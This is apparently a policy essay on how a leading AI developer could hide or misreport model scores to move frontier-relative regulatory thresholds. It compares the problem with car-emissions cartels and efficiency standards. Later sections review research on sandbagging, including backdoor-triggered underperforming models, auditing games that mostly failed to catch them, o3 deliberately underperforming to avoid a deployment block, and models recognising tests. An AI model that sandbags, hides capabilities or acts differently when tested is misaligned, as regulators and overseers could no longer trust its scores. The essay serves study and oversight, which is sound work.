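The American export rule of January 2025 counted only open-weight models as available. Under a rule like that, L can sell access to its 170 model without loosening its rivals' duties. Those duties would loosen only if L published the weights, which it already has strong commercial reasons to avoid.

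### Competitor clauses

A clause might require a developer to hold back only when it has a clear lead, say 10 points. L's public lead over A is 8 points and its real lead is 18, so L can escape outside pressure to honour the clause by hiding its best model. L still has the duty, since its managers know how capable the hidden model is. But if L is the only judge of its own lead, nobody else can point out that the clause applies.

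L can't be certain either, because A may have a hidden model at 165, which would cut L's lead to 5 points. If every company keeps its best model hidden and assumes that its rivals do the same, no company has to consider itself the clear leader. I think this is the most realistic way for secrecy to weaken a competitor clause, because it requires no dishonesty.

Clauses like OpenAI's work differently because they let a developer loosen its safeguards after a rival goes ahead without comparable ones. If L releases the 170 model with weak safeguards, A may be able to cut its own. If L hides the model, A would first have to confirm rigorously that it exists and lacks safeguards, which it probably can't do, so L's secrecy keeps A's safeguards stronger.

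### Time-lag rules

The nine-month rule proposed by the AI Futures Project starts the clock when training ends, so L may use its 170 model for AI research from 1 October, whether or not it sells access. Rivals may use it from the same date if L sells access and its terms allow such research. Hiding the model before October gives L no extra research time, because nobody may use it for research until then. From October on, each month of hiding gives L another month as the only developer able to use its best model for research.

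If the clock started at release, hiding the model would delay L's own research. A release on 1 July would allow research use from 1 April, and a model that L never released could never do AI research. This rule removes the advantage of secrecy but creates pressure to release early, perhaps before the safety work is done. L might also sell the model to one friendly customer at an enormous price to start the clock.

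### When withholding pays

Let S be the profit that L loses each month by keeping the model off the market. U is the value L gets from having the model to itself, and B is what L gains because its rivals have duties they would otherwise escape. Withholding pays when

U + B > S

U is easy to overestimate. L can use the model in its own work whether or not it sells access, so U should include only what a release would take away. Customers would occupy chips that could otherwise run experiments, and rivals could train their models on the new model's outputs. Followers evidently gain a lot from what leaders release. The AI Futures Project estimates that China's raw capability lag is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped improving their models, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using American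 algorithms.

L's gain from A's duties is easy to overestimate too. L gains only if A raises its prices, launches later or loses customers, and some of those customers will go to B and C, which have no duties. Suppose A's duties cost it $20 million a month and L gains $5 million from this. If S is $400 million and U is $250 million, L should sell the model. The rule would change L's decision only if U were between $395 million and $400 million.

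B would be much larger if the duties delayed A's next model instead of just adding paperwork. If the delay were worth $100 million a month to L, the rule would change the decision for any U between $300 million and $400 million. A rule that lets a government block a launch, as Amodei's November outline does, therefore gives the leader more reason to manipulate it than a rule that requires a report.

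The gain also may not last long. The lead changes often, and once any rival reveals a model above 162, A falls out of scope regardless of what L does. If A has already paid for its tests by then, L has gained very little by keeping A in scope.

### Other reasons for keeping a model back

A company may withhold a model because it is dangerous, because serving it costs too much, or because rivals would learn from it. Outsiders can't tell these reasons apart. A delay for safety can benefit L under the rule even if L didn't intend it to.

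Some evidence would help to distinguish the motives. A company that is worried about misuse or short of chips has no obvious reason to hide the model's score from a regulator. A company worried about trade secrets might hesitate, but it could report a score without describing its methods. Refusing even a confidential report to a regulator that could keep a secret would make L look more suspicious. Repeatedly releasing versions just below the score that would free its closest rival would also be suspicious. Internal emails would be better evidence than either.

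No evidence has emerged that Anthropic or OpenAI withheld models in 2026, such as Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, to change their rivals' duties. The companies' explanations and the press reports concern misuse, control and unfinished research. This isn't strong evidence that developers would resist the temptation. They have had little to gain so far, because American state laws use fixed thresholds and the European rules don't automatically release a rival from its duties.

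### The ratchet effect and raising rivals' costs

Economists have studied the same problem in other regulated industries, where a firm that reveals a better product may change the standard for everyone. If a regulator sees that a firm can do better and demands more of it in future, the firm has a reason to do less now, which is known as the ratchet effect. But a stricter standard may hurt competitors more than it hurts the firm, in which case the firm gains by raising its rivals' costs. Puller (2006) modelled regulated industries with a few large firms and concluded that a firm's incentive to influence the standard depends on which effect is larger.

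For example, suppose a carmaker can halve its cars' emissions for €200 a car, and the regulator will require every carmaker to do the same if it learns of the technology. If competitors need €500 a car and the market price rises by €300, the carmaker earns €100 more on each car and should reveal the technology. If competitors need €210 a car and the price rises by only €150, the carmaker loses €50 on each car and should keep the technology secret.

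Firms sometimes ask for stricter rules. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019) combines a formal model with a study of American health and safety standards, and finds that companies can obtain stricter standards on their own products by choosing what scientific information to give regulators. Regulators depend on the companies for this information, much as an AI regulator depends on developers for scores.

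When the best product sets an environmental standard, a better product makes the rule stricter for everyone else. A better AI model can instead free other developers from a duty that applies only near the frontier, because it raises the threshold. L can therefore raise its rivals' costs by hiding its model's capabilities, whereas a leading carmaker does so by showing what it can build.

The AI Futures Project proposes reserving most of a company's compute for customers and safety research, with the government adjusting the shares after measuring capabilities. The ratchet effect could apply to AI more directly under this proposal, because a company that revealed rapid progress might face tighter limits. The group expects that companies might try to make their models look weaker for this reason.

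### The American smog-control case

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. Time's *Autos* reported the charge that they had been "hindering and delaying" antipollution devices since 1953. The government had encouraged carmakers to cooperate on pollution control, and the suit alleged that they had used this cooperation to delay progress. Seven smaller manufacturers were alleged co-conspirators but not defendants.

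The carmakers were probably trying to avoid a collective form of the ratchet effect. Regulators find it hard to require a device that nobody has developed, and any company that installed one early would make it harder for the others to claim it was impractical. But a company with a good device might still have gained by installing it first, and an agreement would have removed the risk that one would.

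The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), described the alleged conspiracy as covering the research, development, manufacture and installation of the equipment, and the purchase of outsiders' patents. A grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without issuing an indictment. The two sides settled after eight months of negotiation. States, cities and others who wanted to claim damages asked for an admission of liability, but the companies refused to settle on those terms. The court approved the settlement in October 1969, so no court decided whether the conspiracy had happened.

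According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), the settlement prohibited the companies from sharing confidential information on emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. A revised version, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), still banned agreements to delay installing devices or to stop companies from making individual statements to regulators, but it allowed joint statements and was due to expire after five years.

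### The European emissions-cleaning cartel

The European case has better evidence because the companies admitted taking part. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Injecting more can clean the exhaust better, but it requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. European law set a fixed limit on emissions, so a carmaker that cleaned beyond it used extra space and weight for no legal benefit.

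On 25 June 2009 Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on small AdBlue tanks that would last 10,000 km. According to the European Commission's official summary of its decision, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji* (2021), they assumed that cars would use 0.8 to 1.0 litres per 1,000 km, which implies a tank of 8 to 10 litres. They knew that in some real driving conditions, using more AdBlue could clean the exhaust better than the law required, but they signalled to each other that they wouldn't aim to do so. Their coordination lasted until October 2014.

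The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler, which had reported the cartel, avoided a fine of about €727 million. Because this was its first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, with no price fixing or division of customers, the Commission cut the fines by 20%. According to the press release reprinted in EACCNY's *Antitrust*, the Commission did not decide whether the cars met the legal limit or cleaned beyond it. It also dropped a related charge about filters for petrol cars because it had too little evidence.

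So the Commission established that there was an agreement, but not that it made any particular car dirtier. The companies never adopted a uniform tank size, and according to the official summary, their actual tanks were much larger than the ones they had discussed. BMW emphasises this in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, adding that it fitted most vehicles with two tanks. The Commission didn't have to prove an effect, because it treated the agreement as an infringement by its nature.

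In both cases several companies had to cooperate, since any one of them could have spoiled the plan by installing better equipment. L needs no partner to keep A under its duties, because L alone has the 170 model. That makes the tactic easier to carry out and harder to discover. Daimler confessed to avoid a fine, but a company acting alone has no partner who might confess. Antitrust law, which both governments used, is mainly useful against agreements and would be much harder to use against a company that decided not to launch a product.

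### Japan's Top Runner standards

Since 1999, Japan has set energy-efficiency standards based on the most efficient product on the market in each category. According to a presentation published by APEC, an intergovernmental forum of Pacific economies, the government allows for expected technological progress and sets a target that manufacturers must meet three to ten years later. The programme covered 11 products at the start and 23 by 2009.

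This could produce a strong ratchet effect, since a manufacturer that launches an unusually efficient refrigerator raises its own future target along with everyone else's. But it already knows how to meet that target, while its competitors may not. Customers may also pay for the efficient refrigerator this year, years before the stricter target takes effect.

The IEA's *Top Runner Programme* (2024) describes how each manufacturer has to meet the target on the weighted average of its products in a category. Averaging makes the rule easier to comply with. If the target is 80 units of electricity, a company that sells equal numbers of models using 70 and 88 units complies, with an average of 79. It can keep selling the cheap, inefficient model only because it also sells the efficient one, which gives it a reason to bring the efficient one to market.

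The APEC presentation reports that every product category improved by more than the government had initially expected. This is evidence against manufacturers widely holding back their best products, but it's not conclusive. If they had held products back before the government set its targets, its expectations would have been too easy to beat. *Energy Efficiency Standards for Japanese Appliances*, an early review of the programme, also found that the standards worked well, though it noted unresolved problems inherent in the method.

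One such weakness is that the best product may be a poor guide to what is possible. APEC's *Household Appliances in Japan and the Philippines* points out that its efficiency may differ from the level that is technically and economically feasible for others. One company may have an expensive design that nobody else can sensibly copy. The best product on sale may also be worse than what the industry could make, and a standard based on products in shops doesn't show that gap. A public frontier has the same limitation when L keeps its 170 model hidden.

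### The best-performer floor in the Clean Air Act

American law bases the minimum standard for some toxic air pollutants on the cleanest plants. Under the Clean Air Act, as quoted by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, the standard for a new plant can't be weaker than what the "best controlled similar source" achieves in practice. For existing plants, the minimum is the average of the best-performing 12% in a group of thirty or more, or of the best five in a smaller group. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls this minimum the floor and can set a stricter standard if it is achievable.

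Averaging limits how much any one plant can affect the standard. If a group has 200 plants and the EPA has data on all of them, 24 plants determine the floor for existing plants. A plant that improved its performance would shift the average only slightly, so it would have little reason to avoid improving. The floor for new plants depends on a single best source, so one plant's performance matters far more.

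The calculation includes only plants for which the EPA has emissions information. The agency ranks them using data from questionnaires and other sources (EPA, 2015). If it had data on only 50 of the 200 plants, just six would determine the floor, and the floor would be too lax if the cleanest plants were among the other 150.

The Act doesn't specify how the EPA should calculate what the best plants achieve, and that has caused disputes. In one case, according to the D.C. Circuit, the agency treated the control technology of the median plant among the best 12% as the "average". The Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued that the resulting floors broke the law.

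Another dispute was about the allowance the EPA adds to a plant's measured average emissions because they change from day to day. NACAA (2012), an association of state and local air-quality agencies, objected that this allowance was too large in the EPA's proposed rule for boilers. The EPA's averages were generally correct to within a few percent, but in most categories the allowance made the floor for new boilers, based on the single best unit, laxer than the floor for existing ones, based on an average of several good units.

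Suppose the best unit averages 10 and has an allowance of 15, which gives a floor of 25. If the top 12% average 14 with an allowance of 6, their floor is 20, so the cleaner unit produces the weaker standard. NACAA criticized the EPA's method and didn't accuse anyone of hiding a clean boiler. So a rule based on the best performer can give a perverse result without any manipulation, just because the agency handles uncertainty badly.

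These cases support the theory only in part. Carmakers in Europe agreed not to do better than the law required, and the Justice Department accused American ones of something similar. But the Japanese and Clean Air Act evidence doesn't show a single firm withholding its best performance to change a standard. I think L's tactic is plausible but unproven, and more likely where one company's result determines the whole standard and withholding would lose it few customers.

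### Leaders who propose to set the pace

The theory of raising rivals' costs also gives a reason to be suspicious when a leading company asks for regulation. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, argues that competitors can use regulation to raise each other's costs or shut out competition entirely. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is similarly suspicious of Amodei's September essay, which he describes as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". He believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and expects it to revise its proposals whenever they hinder it.

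Karpf's strongest example is outside testing. Amodei wants the government to require all companies to adopt practices that Anthropic already has, so the requirement would burden Anthropic less than its rivals. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would be independent, because they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic and would work beside people who earn several times as much. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. He argues that bank supervisors are different because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

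A slowdown would also hurt the leader, Anthropic, which would lose revenue from models it launched later and have to limit its use of its own best research tools. Since Karpf wrote, Anthropic has delayed its next training run, and Amodei has called for binding legislation, which answers some of Karpf's complaint about self-regulation. Anthropic could still benefit from a slowdown, since a company can lose money from a policy and still gain on its rivals.

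Whether the leader gains depends on the kind of limit. If L is at 170, A is at 152, and both improve by 1.3 points a month, as the frontier recently has, L is about 14 months ahead. A speed limit that halves everyone's progress keeps the gap at 18 points but stretches it to about 28 months. A ceiling at 175 lets L gain only 5 more points, and A catches up in about 18 months. I would therefore take L proposing a ceiling as better evidence of sincerity than L proposing a speed limit.

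The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown based on compute would apply to all frontier companies equally, so a government couldn't use it to punish one it disliked. This is an advantage over a system that depends on assessors' judgements of risk. But equal percentages would preserve larger companies' lead in compute. The group's example shares leave 5% of compute for improving capabilities, so a company with a million chips would keep 50,000 for that work, while one with 200,000 would keep 10,000.

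A company with few customers would do worse. Because 70% of the chips in use must serve customers, a company with 1,000 chips but customers for only 100 could run about 143, and only seven could work on capabilities. The rule would cover only frontier companies, so a small start-up might escape it, but a well-funded challenger with a strong model and no product would still be covered. Established sellers would have a fairly good reason to support the rule even if they also sincerely wanted to slow down.

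Companies that tried to agree on a limit without government involvement might also have trouble with antitrust law, given how the European Commission treated the AdBlue agreement in *Case AT.40178* (2021). In a letter sent on the day of that decision, the Commission's competition department saw no reason to investigate the carmakers for preparing a common position on future legislation, provided they didn't use it to coordinate their conduct in the market. Under European law, AI companies are therefore probably safer together asking legislators for a speed limit than agreeing on one among themselves.

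## Test results that understate or overstate a model

A developer that withholds nothing and lets testers use its model can still shift the frontier, because the model's score may be too low or too high. Such a score may mislead the developer as much as the regulator.

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model can do and what a test draws out of it. If M is the measured score, C the true capability and g the gap, then

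C = M + g

Testers never try everything, so g is rarely zero. It can be large for three different reasons, and an outsider who sees only M can't tell which one applies.

### Three causes of a low score

The most common cause of understated results is probably weak elicitation with no intent to deceive. Testers run out of time, use a poor harness or set the model's effort too low. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 tripled when OpenAI changed two settings. Refusals also lower scores. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how developers try to limit these problems. They prompt every model in a comparison the same way, repeat tests with varied prompts, compare models at similar stages of development, and check whether refusals or sandbagging explain a low score.

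A developer can also deliberately lower a model's score by training it to do badly on certain questions or by choosing weak settings without disclosing them. Undisclosed weak settings look just like carelessness from outside. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) points out that a developer may also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model and only suppress it. The model then fails the test, and the developer reports the failure in good faith even though the model still has the knowledge.

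A model may also underperform without being told to, if its training has taught it to avoid the consequences of a high score. The developer may then be as misinformed about the model's abilities as everyone else. Penalties could deter a company from rigging a test, but here they would mostly encourage it to look harder for underperformance.

### Who gains from a low score

Customers and investors like high scores, but under most rules that compare models, a developer benefits when its own model scores low and another developer's scores high.

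| Kind of rule | Score a developer would like for its own model | Score it would like for a rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| Duty near the top | Low | High, because that raises the line |
| Restriction above the available level | Low | High, if the rival's model counts as available |
| Competitor clause that binds only a clear leader | Low | High |
| Competitor clause that a rival's dangerous model triggers | No effect | High |
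| Time-lag rule | No effect | No effect |
| Fixed compute line | No effect | No effect |

The European AI Act belongs partly in the last row and partly in the first, because a provider above the compute threshold can use poor benchmark results to argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Amodei's waiting period, which applies only to a model with significantly greater capabilities, would give developers a reason to seek a low score for the new model or a generous one for its predecessor.

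Companies' internal procedures can reward low scores even where no law does. The Frontier Model Forum describes "relative capability assessments", in which a developer judges a new model safe enough because it scores below an older model the developer has already cleared. A model that scores higher may need expensive further tests, some with human volunteers.

For a model on sale, the incentives to overstate and understate its score partly cancel out, because a company can't easily advertise Alder at 163 and report it to a regulator at 150. An unreleased model has no advertisements to contradict the report, so a misleadingly low score is most likely to go unnoticed for the models that outsiders know least about.

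### Models that can miss a target on purpose

According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Van der Weij and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2024 that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance. The 2024 work also showed that either the model or the people running it could influence the scores. The models were following instructions in these experiments, so the results show that they could underperform but not how often they would do so unprompted.

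*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment that tested the same ability more finely. The experimenters measured each model's normal score on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, then told the model to reach a particular accuracy and compared the two scores. Models that reasoned better and followed instructions more closely were more susceptible to sandbagging. This makes F harder to identify, because the models closest to the frontier are probably the ones best able to produce a false score.

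*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains an old test for the crudest kind of faking. Psychologists who suspect a patient of feigning memory loss ask multiple-choice questions. Someone who really doesn't know the answers will score at about chance, and someone who scores well below chance must know the right answers to avoid them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser gets about 25 right and would get 10 or fewer only about once in 7,000 attempts.

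The test didn't work well on small language models in a pilot study. When the experimenters told Llama-3-8B to underperform, it mostly favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer, according to *Option-Order Randomisation*. A more capable model could aim for a mediocre but believable score, well above chance, and the test would not detect the underperformance.

Models may find it harder to underperform deliberately on tests that require working code. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that prompts designed to make models suspect a test led them to underperform, but not on coding, where they wrote in their reasoning that they intended to do badly and then produced correct code. This is encouraging, but it covers only models influenced by prompts. A few months earlier, other researchers had trained models to underperform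 on coding and hacking tasks, and those models did so without announcing it.

### An experiment with hidden sandbaggers

Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI on the most thorough test of whether auditors can catch sandbagging. A "red team" prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B that behaved like a much smaller model unless a hidden trigger appeared in the input. (Unlike Alder, these are real models.) Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three did not sandbag, though the red team gave two of them harmless quirks, such as switching between languages, to make them look suspicious.

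A "blue team" of three or four people then had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but couldn't train them. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models of sandbagging and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

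In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models on correct examples. It caught Cedar and cleared one honest model, but lost confidence in its correct earlier suspicion of Oak, so it got two of the five models right. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the team may have overstated its certainty, but it also ranked the models poorly.

| Method | Access it needs | Result |
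|---|---|---|
| Reading answers and reasoning, partly with AI agents | Test transcripts | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on honest models |
| Trying many prompts | Ordinary use of the model | Honest models often improved as much as sandbaggers |
| Looking for signs of deception in internal activity | The model's weights | Picked out Cedar, but harmless quirks also set it off |
| Adding random noise to the model (after the game) | The weights | Best scores rose 9% on average where models sandbagged and 4% where they didn't |
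| Training on one correct example of the tested task | Permission to train | Recovered the hidden ability of both sandbaggers, but raised some honest models too |
| Training on an example of a different task | Permission to train | Worked on Cedar and failed on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | Permission to train | No gain, and most scores fell |

One honest model, Yew, was an unmodified copy of the small reference model, padded to look larger. The blue team put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%, largely because its apparent size led them to expect more. Regulators could easily make the same mistake with an expensive model that turned out to be mediocre.

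The red team could train the underperformance directly into the models, so the experiment resembles a dishonest developer more than a model that sandbags on its own. Models that reason their way to sandbagging might be easier to catch, because auditors could read the reasoning, or harder, if the models adapted to the auditors' methods. The experiment also had only ten models, including those in an easier trial game, and one team of auditors, too few to give a reliable detection rate. It does show that a determined developer could defeat auditors who only read answers and try prompts.

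### Recovering ability through further training

Only further training on the tested task recovered all the hidden ability. The blue team trained the suspect model repeatedly on a stronger model's solution to a single problem, then reran the whole test. Cedar improved by roughly as much as it had been holding back. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, but when the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

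The size of such a gain is hard to interpret, because training on a test's own tasks can teach a model new skills as well as uncover ability it was hiding. Oak did only 13 points better when the researchers supplied its trigger, so deliberate underperformance can't explain most of its 35-point gain. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, since the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the example.

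False alarms matter more to someone who wants to punish sandbagging than to a regulator who only needs a score. Suppose the line is at 153 and one training example raises Alder's score from 150 to 156. Alder is then covered, and nobody has to prove why it scored lower at first. The regulator would have to give the competitor's 163-point model the same training, though, because if that model rose to 170, the line would move to 160 and Alder would no longer be covered. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend that developers prioritize removing sandbagging through training, which is more reliable than detecting it.

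Further research has supported the basic result. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls training on a few correct examples the most widely used approach, and proposes changes to a model's internal components that reveal hidden ability while barely affecting honest models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) sets a few of a model's internal values to those it has when answering honestly. In eleven models that researchers had trained to underperform, this recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance, about as much as further training did.

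Reference-grafting could fail if an auditor doesn't know what caused the sandbagging. Prompting, supervised training and reinforcement learning each left a different internal pattern, so the auditor might look for the wrong one. But a pattern that the researchers derived from school-level science questions also uncovered hidden knowledge about hazardous subjects, so an auditor might not need dangerous material to run the test.

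Almost all of these successes involve models that researchers had deliberately locked, on tasks with clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons. For open-ended research, there may be no correct examples to train on. An auditor could use reinforcement learning instead, but that works only if the model sometimes produces good work to reward. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to resist elicitation by reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still performing well on related ones.

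### Models that recognise a test

A model can selectively underperform on tests only if it has some sign that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two ways of measuring it. Researchers can count how often a model mentions being tested without being prompted, or show it a conversation and ask whether it came from a test.

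In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post, OpenAI and Apollo Research examined part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training hadn't included tasks of that kind. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

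So the 20.6% is not evidence that o3's capability scores were too low, though the same post contains evidence that comes closer. The researchers gave o3 a set of questions and let it learn that a score above a certain level would block its deployment. The finished model deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at the end of reinforcement learning. When the researchers reversed the threat, so that a low score would block deployment, the growth in reasoning about the test disappeared. The model was responding to the stated consequence. A law that imposes duties on high scorers could also give a model a reason to underperform, and future models may have read about such laws. But o3 learned of the threat during the test, and nobody has shown that a model would act on a law it knew only from its training data.

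Newer measurements mostly use direct questions. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. It reports AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed-model families. A 2025 benchmark had already found values up to 0.83, so the improvement is gradual.

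These scores also have an elicitation gap. A set of questions that worked well on one company's model lowered the measured awareness of other models by up to 0.08, more than the difference between many of the models. Li and colleagues also assume that the models answer honestly. A model that hides its abilities could hide its awareness first, and they say that nobody has tested whether any model does this.

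A model's answers are a poor guide to what it has registered internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that test prompts could be distinguished from ordinary ones by the internal activity of all six open-weight models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and models were hardly more likely to mention a test on the prompts that looked most test-like internally than on others. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that frontier models rarely mentioned being tested, and treats that rate as a lower bound on their awareness.

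More reinforcement learning seems to make models mention being tested more often. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, an open model did so in about 1% of cases after pretraining. A later version did so roughly twice as often as the one before it, and the only difference between the two was about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Developers of frontier models use a lot of reinforcement learning.

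Recognising a test doesn't by itself change a model's score. If the test uses the same tasks that users bring, the model will be just as suspicious in real use, so the result will still be informative, as the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* notes. The best evidence that awareness changes behaviour comes from tests of conduct. Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested made it more likely to misbehave in some cases. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. There is much less evidence for capability tests, where most examples of sandbagging are still ones that researchers have produced in the laboratory.

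### Scores that are too high

An overstated score loosens a frontier-relative rule just as a mistaken intelligence report does. If a competitor's real score of 158 is reported as 163, the threshold becomes 153 instead of 148, and Alder, at 150, escapes its duties. The competitor may have overstated its score only to have a good launch. In METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of how to treat cheating was enough to move the model from the middle of the field to far ahead of it.

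Selective publication can make a model look better than it is. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer, and these votes determine the models' ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues reported that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the result they liked, including Meta, which had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

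Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions of a model and reports only the highest rating. If chance gives each rating a standard error of 10 points, the reported rating will on average be about 20 points too high. If the versions differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real, but its rating will still tend to include some luck. A company facing a rule that rewards low scores could report the lowest rating instead, which would be about 40 points below the highest if the versions were equally good.

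Contamination is the other common cause. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data, so that the model can remember solutions instead of working them out. If a model recalls a share s of the answers and would solve a share p of the rest, its score is

s + (1 − s) × p

A model that could solve half the problems without having seen the answers, and has memorized the answers to a tenth of them, will score 55%. Under the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, those extra 5 percentage points add about 2.5 index points on a benchmark with a shallow slope like WeirdML's, and about 1 on one with a steep slope like ARC-AGI's. The index combines many benchmarks, so one contaminated test would move it by less, but a rule that relied on a single benchmark would include the full error.

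In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that developers had used for about 18 months to compare their models. OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

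The same benchmark therefore both inflated and lowered scores. The faulty checks affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the set, so a model that solved every problem correctly could still have failed many of them, while a model that had memorized the published solutions would have passed. Near the top of the table, a difference of a few points might have reflected memory as much as skill. A regulator who had chosen this benchmark in 2024 to measure F would have been comparing the leading models partly on what was in their training data.

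### Whether auditors would notice

The AI Futures Project has proposed compute limits that would give companies a reason to sandbag, but it thinks sandbagging "seems likely to be detectable". It suggests that auditors could train the models further on AI research tasks, and that AI systems could review all of a company's research for signs that it had trained a model to sandbag.

The second method works better against a dishonest company, because training a model to fail takes data, code and computing time, and several employees would probably know about it. Cedar's answers did not reveal the deception, but a record of how the red team made Cedar would have revealed it in minutes. However, the AI reviewers would need complete records and would have to be less easily fooled than those in the auditing game, one of which found an honest model's score of 49.9% suspicious because it was so close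 to half.

A company could also get a low score without training the model to underperform, by submitting an early version, using a weak harness or allowing too few attempts. The training records would contain no evidence of sandbagging, but auditors who ran their own tests on the latest version would probably notice that the score was too low. If the model underperforms without the company's direction, there may be no record of anyone deciding that it should.

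That leaves the first method, further training, which has worked well where a correct example exists, as in much programming and many short research tasks. It is unproven for long, open-ended research, where the AI Futures Project most needs it. The group's claim is plausible when a company rigs a test and auditors have full access to its records and models. It is much weaker when a model sandbags on its own during research that is hard to grade, and auditors without inside access shouldn't rely on it at all.

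### What a public interface can establish

In practice, an auditor who wants to rule out a low score would need:

- permission to train the latest version of the model, or a copy of its weights
- a version that doesn't refuse requests, with its full reasoning visible
- test tasks that the company hasn't seen, and correct solutions to some of them
- the records of how the company trained and tested its models, and the chance to question staff
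- enough time, since the blue team failed to catch Oak mainly because it ran out of hours

The records matter for one more reason, since no test on a model can show that it is the best one the company has.

Someone using the public interface has almost none of this. They test the model with its safeguards on, often can't see its full reasoning and usually can't train it as they like. They may not know which version is answering. If they get a score of 150, the model can do at least that well, provided contamination and lucky selection haven't inflated the result, but a failure shows only that this attempt didn't work.

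Public testing gives only a lower bound on each model's capability, so it can't show for certain whether the rule covers Alder. Alder's duties end if C is below F − d. To be sure that they have ended, a regulator needs an upper bound on C and a lower bound on F, and to be sure that they still apply, it needs a lower bound on C and an upper bound on F. If Alder scores 150 and its competitor 163, the threshold appears to be 153 and Alder appears to be exempt. If better elicitation then raised Alder's score by four points, the rule would cover it again. If the competitor's score also rose by four points, Alder would again be exempt.

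## Rule designs that are harder to manipulate

Better testing makes scores more accurate, but a leading developer still chooses which of its scores outsiders see. Changing how a rule sets the score at which duties begin can make that choice matter less. The examples in this section reuse the numbers from the withholding example. L sells a model that scores 160 and has an unreleased one that scores 170, while its rivals A, B and C score 152, 146 and 140. Duties begin 10 points below the best known model. While L hides the 170 model, the threshold is 150 and duties apply to L and A. Once L reveals it, the threshold rises to 160 and duties apply only to L.

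L can also manipulate the line by releasing early. If its new model scored 171, the line would rise to 161, and the duties would no longer apply to the model L's customers use, which scored 160. This would give L a reason to publish a high score quickly, perhaps before anyone had checked it.

### Counting a model from the end of training

Under this design, the 170 model enters the reference set on 1 January, when L finishes training it. The line immediately moves to 160, A's duties end, and L takes on duties for the new model. L gains nothing by delaying a launch or bringing it forward.

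The regulator has to know that the model exists. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose common danger thresholds for AI companies and would ideally date each model from when it became available inside the company. They accept that a regulator may have to use release dates because companies don't always publish internal availability dates. A company could then delay a release to stay under a threshold, so they suggest outside audits in that case.

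L also has some control over when training ends, so the date of the first full test or first real use is safer if either comes earlier. Counting the model early also has a drawback, because A's duties end based on a score that nobody outside L has checked. If the model's true score is 161, the line should be at 151 and A should still be covered.

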